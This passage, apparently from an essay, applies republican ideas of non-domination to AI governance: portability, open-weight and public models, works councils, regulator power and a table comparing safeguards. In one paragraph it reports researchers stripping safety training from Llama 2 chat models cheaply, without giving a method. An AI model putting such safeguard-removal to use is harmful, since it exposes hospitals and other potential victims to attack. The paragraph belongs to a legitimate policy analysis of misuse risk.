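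She can invoke these rights at any time, without proving that her provider has done anything wrong. But they only help her if she has a better provider to switch to. Pettit similarly argues that a right to leave one's country protects people from domination only if a state that doesn't dominate its citizens will let them in. Portability also doesn't help the rejected loan applicant, who may find that every bank uses the same model. Its main drawback is that easier transfers give thieves another way to get people's data, so companies have to check carefully who is requesting a transfer.

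### Open-weight models and public ownership

Users of an open-weight model can protect themselves without going to a regulator or a court. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI has no technical means of withdrawing a copy that someone has downloaded. It normally has no legal right to do so either, because the licence is perpetual and irrevocable as long as users keep to its terms. Some other developers set more conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, doesn't give companies based in the EU the right to use the models directly.

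Users get this protection only if they can run the model. The smaller OpenAI model runs on a good home computer, but the larger one needs a processor that few individuals own. Open weights give users strong protection against losing the model they already have, but users can still fall behind if the developer stops publishing new versions.

Public ownership of a model could make future releases more certain. Switzerland's parliament, for example, can vote to fund a successor to Apertus, the country's public model, and citizens can elect a different parliament if it doesn't. Apertus's makers published their training data and methods as well as its parameters, so outsiders can look for biases that would be hard to detect from the parameters alone.

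Taxpayers would have to pay for a public model that many of them might find worse than a commercial one. A new government could also cancel the project or put its supporters in charge. An independent board would reduce that danger, as such boards do for some public broadcasters. Users would also need a right to complain to a court or ombudsman, because an individual voter can't do much about a single slanted answer.

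### A say for users and workers

Maas argues that developers dominate the people their systems affect. Her proposal, "design for non-domination", is that anyone who designs an AI system should treat preventing domination as an explicit aim. She thinks explanations and voluntary consultation are not enough, so designers must also consider the laws, political institutions and economic arrangements around the system. She suggests giving participation "teeth" and exploring other ways of owning AI.

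A design team can't carry out most of Maas's proposal. An engineer at a delivery company can add an appeal button to the app, but she can't set up an independent tribunal to hear the appeals. The proposal is therefore mainly a demand on legislators and owners. Engineers can still help, for example by keeping the records that a tribunal would need.

People are fairly often consulted about AI without getting any power over the decisions. In 2023, for example, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot and trained an experimental model on the results, but nothing obliged the company to use the public's principles in its products.

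German works councils, which employees elect, have more power. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council can also bring in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. The employer can't revoke these rights, and the council can use them before the software is in use, whereas a court usually hears a case only after somebody has been harmed.

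The main drawback is delay, and the protection is incomplete. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to let a works council block the use of ChatGPT at a company where employees used it through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did in those accounts. Self-employed couriers don't have a works council. Co-operative ownership, which the labour republicans wanted, would give workers control over the software as well as a veto. But a co-operative of couriers would still need money to build an app, or have to rent one from somebody else.

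AI agents might make such rights easier to use. A courier with no lawyer could have an agent go through her pay records, find the trips for which the delivery company underpaid her and draft a claim. She would need to know that the agent was working for her, which would be doubtful if the company supplied it. Complaints this easy to file could also overwhelm a tribunal, or lead it to answer them automatically.

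People should also limit how much they delegate to AI agents. Citizens can sensibly leave much to representatives and experts, but they learn about public questions by taking part, and going to a meeting shows that they care about the outcome. Ten thousand letters written by AI agents wouldn't show that, even if each accurately described what its sender wanted.

### When the state becomes too strong

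Most of these remedies strengthen the state. To control AI firms, the state needs inspectors who can demand their secrets and officials who can order them to change their models. A government could use the same powers to make every chatbot describe its record more favorably. The Defense Department's threats against Anthropic show that this worry is realistic even in a democracy.

Pettit's general solution is to divide power among bodies that can check one another. According to IEET, he wants to guard against majorities that keep outvoting the same minority, governing parties that change the rules to stay in office, and rich lobbies that buy influence. AI companies are among the rich lobbies. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said many politicians in Washington had failed to pass something similar because they were "captive to special interests".

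To reduce such pressure, Pettit would give some decisions to independent commissions, as many countries do with electoral boundaries. Because this could put experts beyond the public's control, he says the commissioners should include lay people as well as professionals, chosen because they are likely to judge as the public would. They should have a narrow brief, publish regular reports and answer questions from elected representatives. IEET's commentator thinks the reality is likely to be "much grubbier", and says party politics sometimes dominates such appointments in Ireland.

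The conference paper *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* argues that Pettit overlooks the latent power that elected legislators have over ordinary citizens. If that is right, citizens need ways to contest an AI commission's decisions that don't depend on a legislator's help, even if the commission answers to legislators.

The two questions apply to the regulator too. A minister shouldn't be able to dismiss its members at will, and both companies and users should be able to challenge its orders in court. Giving the regulator more power to inspect than to prescribe would also help. For example, the regulator could make a provider disclose that it had instructed a chatbot to favour one political party, but could not dictate what the chatbot said about any party. A legal duty to publish the regulator's orders would make secret pressure easier to challenge.

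All of this still requires citizens who are willing to resist, so Simpson would say that it depends on their virtue. But users have no vote in an AI company and may have no way to find out what it is doing. In a country with working courts and fair elections, a state with divided powers is less dangerous than the company. Where the government controls the courts, giving it power over AI companies could easily make people less free.

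### When open weights arm private parties

The irrevocability that makes open-weight models good protection also makes them dangerous. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from several of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. Suppose 20 million people can run a far more capable model, and one in a million of them would use it to attack a hospital's computers:

20 million × 0.000001 = 20 attackers

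The provider of a hosted model could detect some of these people and close their accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model couldn't cut off their access even if it knew who they were. It also couldn't stop a violent man from using his copy to track down his former wife. Releasing the weights protects a hospital from its provider but may expose it to criminals, and republicans have to count both effects.

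A single rule for all models would be a poor compromise. A model that translates letters and summarises patients' notes gives attackers little that they don't already have, so the case for publishing it is strong. The case is much weaker for a model that can break into well-defended computers or help someone make a biological weapon. For models between these extremes, delay has an advantage because officials can end it if it proves unnecessary, but they can't undo a release.

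Delaying the release of open models also harms the people who rely on them. If open models are already four months behind the best hosted ones and officials hold back the next release for another eight, their users will be a year behind. Hosted providers would gain customers from the delay, so they have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of releasing open models. Republicans would therefore not let developers alone decide which models are too dangerous to publish. An independent body could decide under a published test, and developers and users could appeal. While a model was on hold, the law could require its provider to give hospitals and other likely targets of attack access for their own defence, so that they wouldn't depend on the provider's generosity.

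### The safeguards compared

In the table, a safeguard scores well on the first question if the party it restrains can't withdraw it alone. It scores well on the second if the person affected can use it without anyone's permission.

| Safeguard | Who can revoke it? | Who can invoke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises, including the White House Accord | Weak: the company | Weak: nobody outside the company |
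| EU powers over general-purpose models | Strong: only EU legislators | Partial: the Commission, though some companies can complain to it |
| Compulsory audits in Illinois | Fairly strong: the state legislature or Congress | Partial: the law requires an audit every year, but it checks safety practices, not individual grievances |
| Explanation and appeal | Fairly strong: legislators, who have already replaced one such law in Colorado | Strong if an outside body can overturn the decision, partial if only the company's own reviewer can |
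| Portability and competition | Partial: legislators can repeal the rights, and competitors can close or adopt the same terms | Strong for customers, but useless to people judged by AI that others chose |
| Open-weight models | Strong for existing copies, weak for future versions | Strong for people with the hardware and skill to run them |
| Public ownership | Partial: the government or parliament, unless an independent board is in charge | Partial: voters together, and individuals if they can go to a court or ombudsman |
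| Works councils with a veto | Strong: only legislators | Strong for employees who have elected a council, absent for the self-employed |
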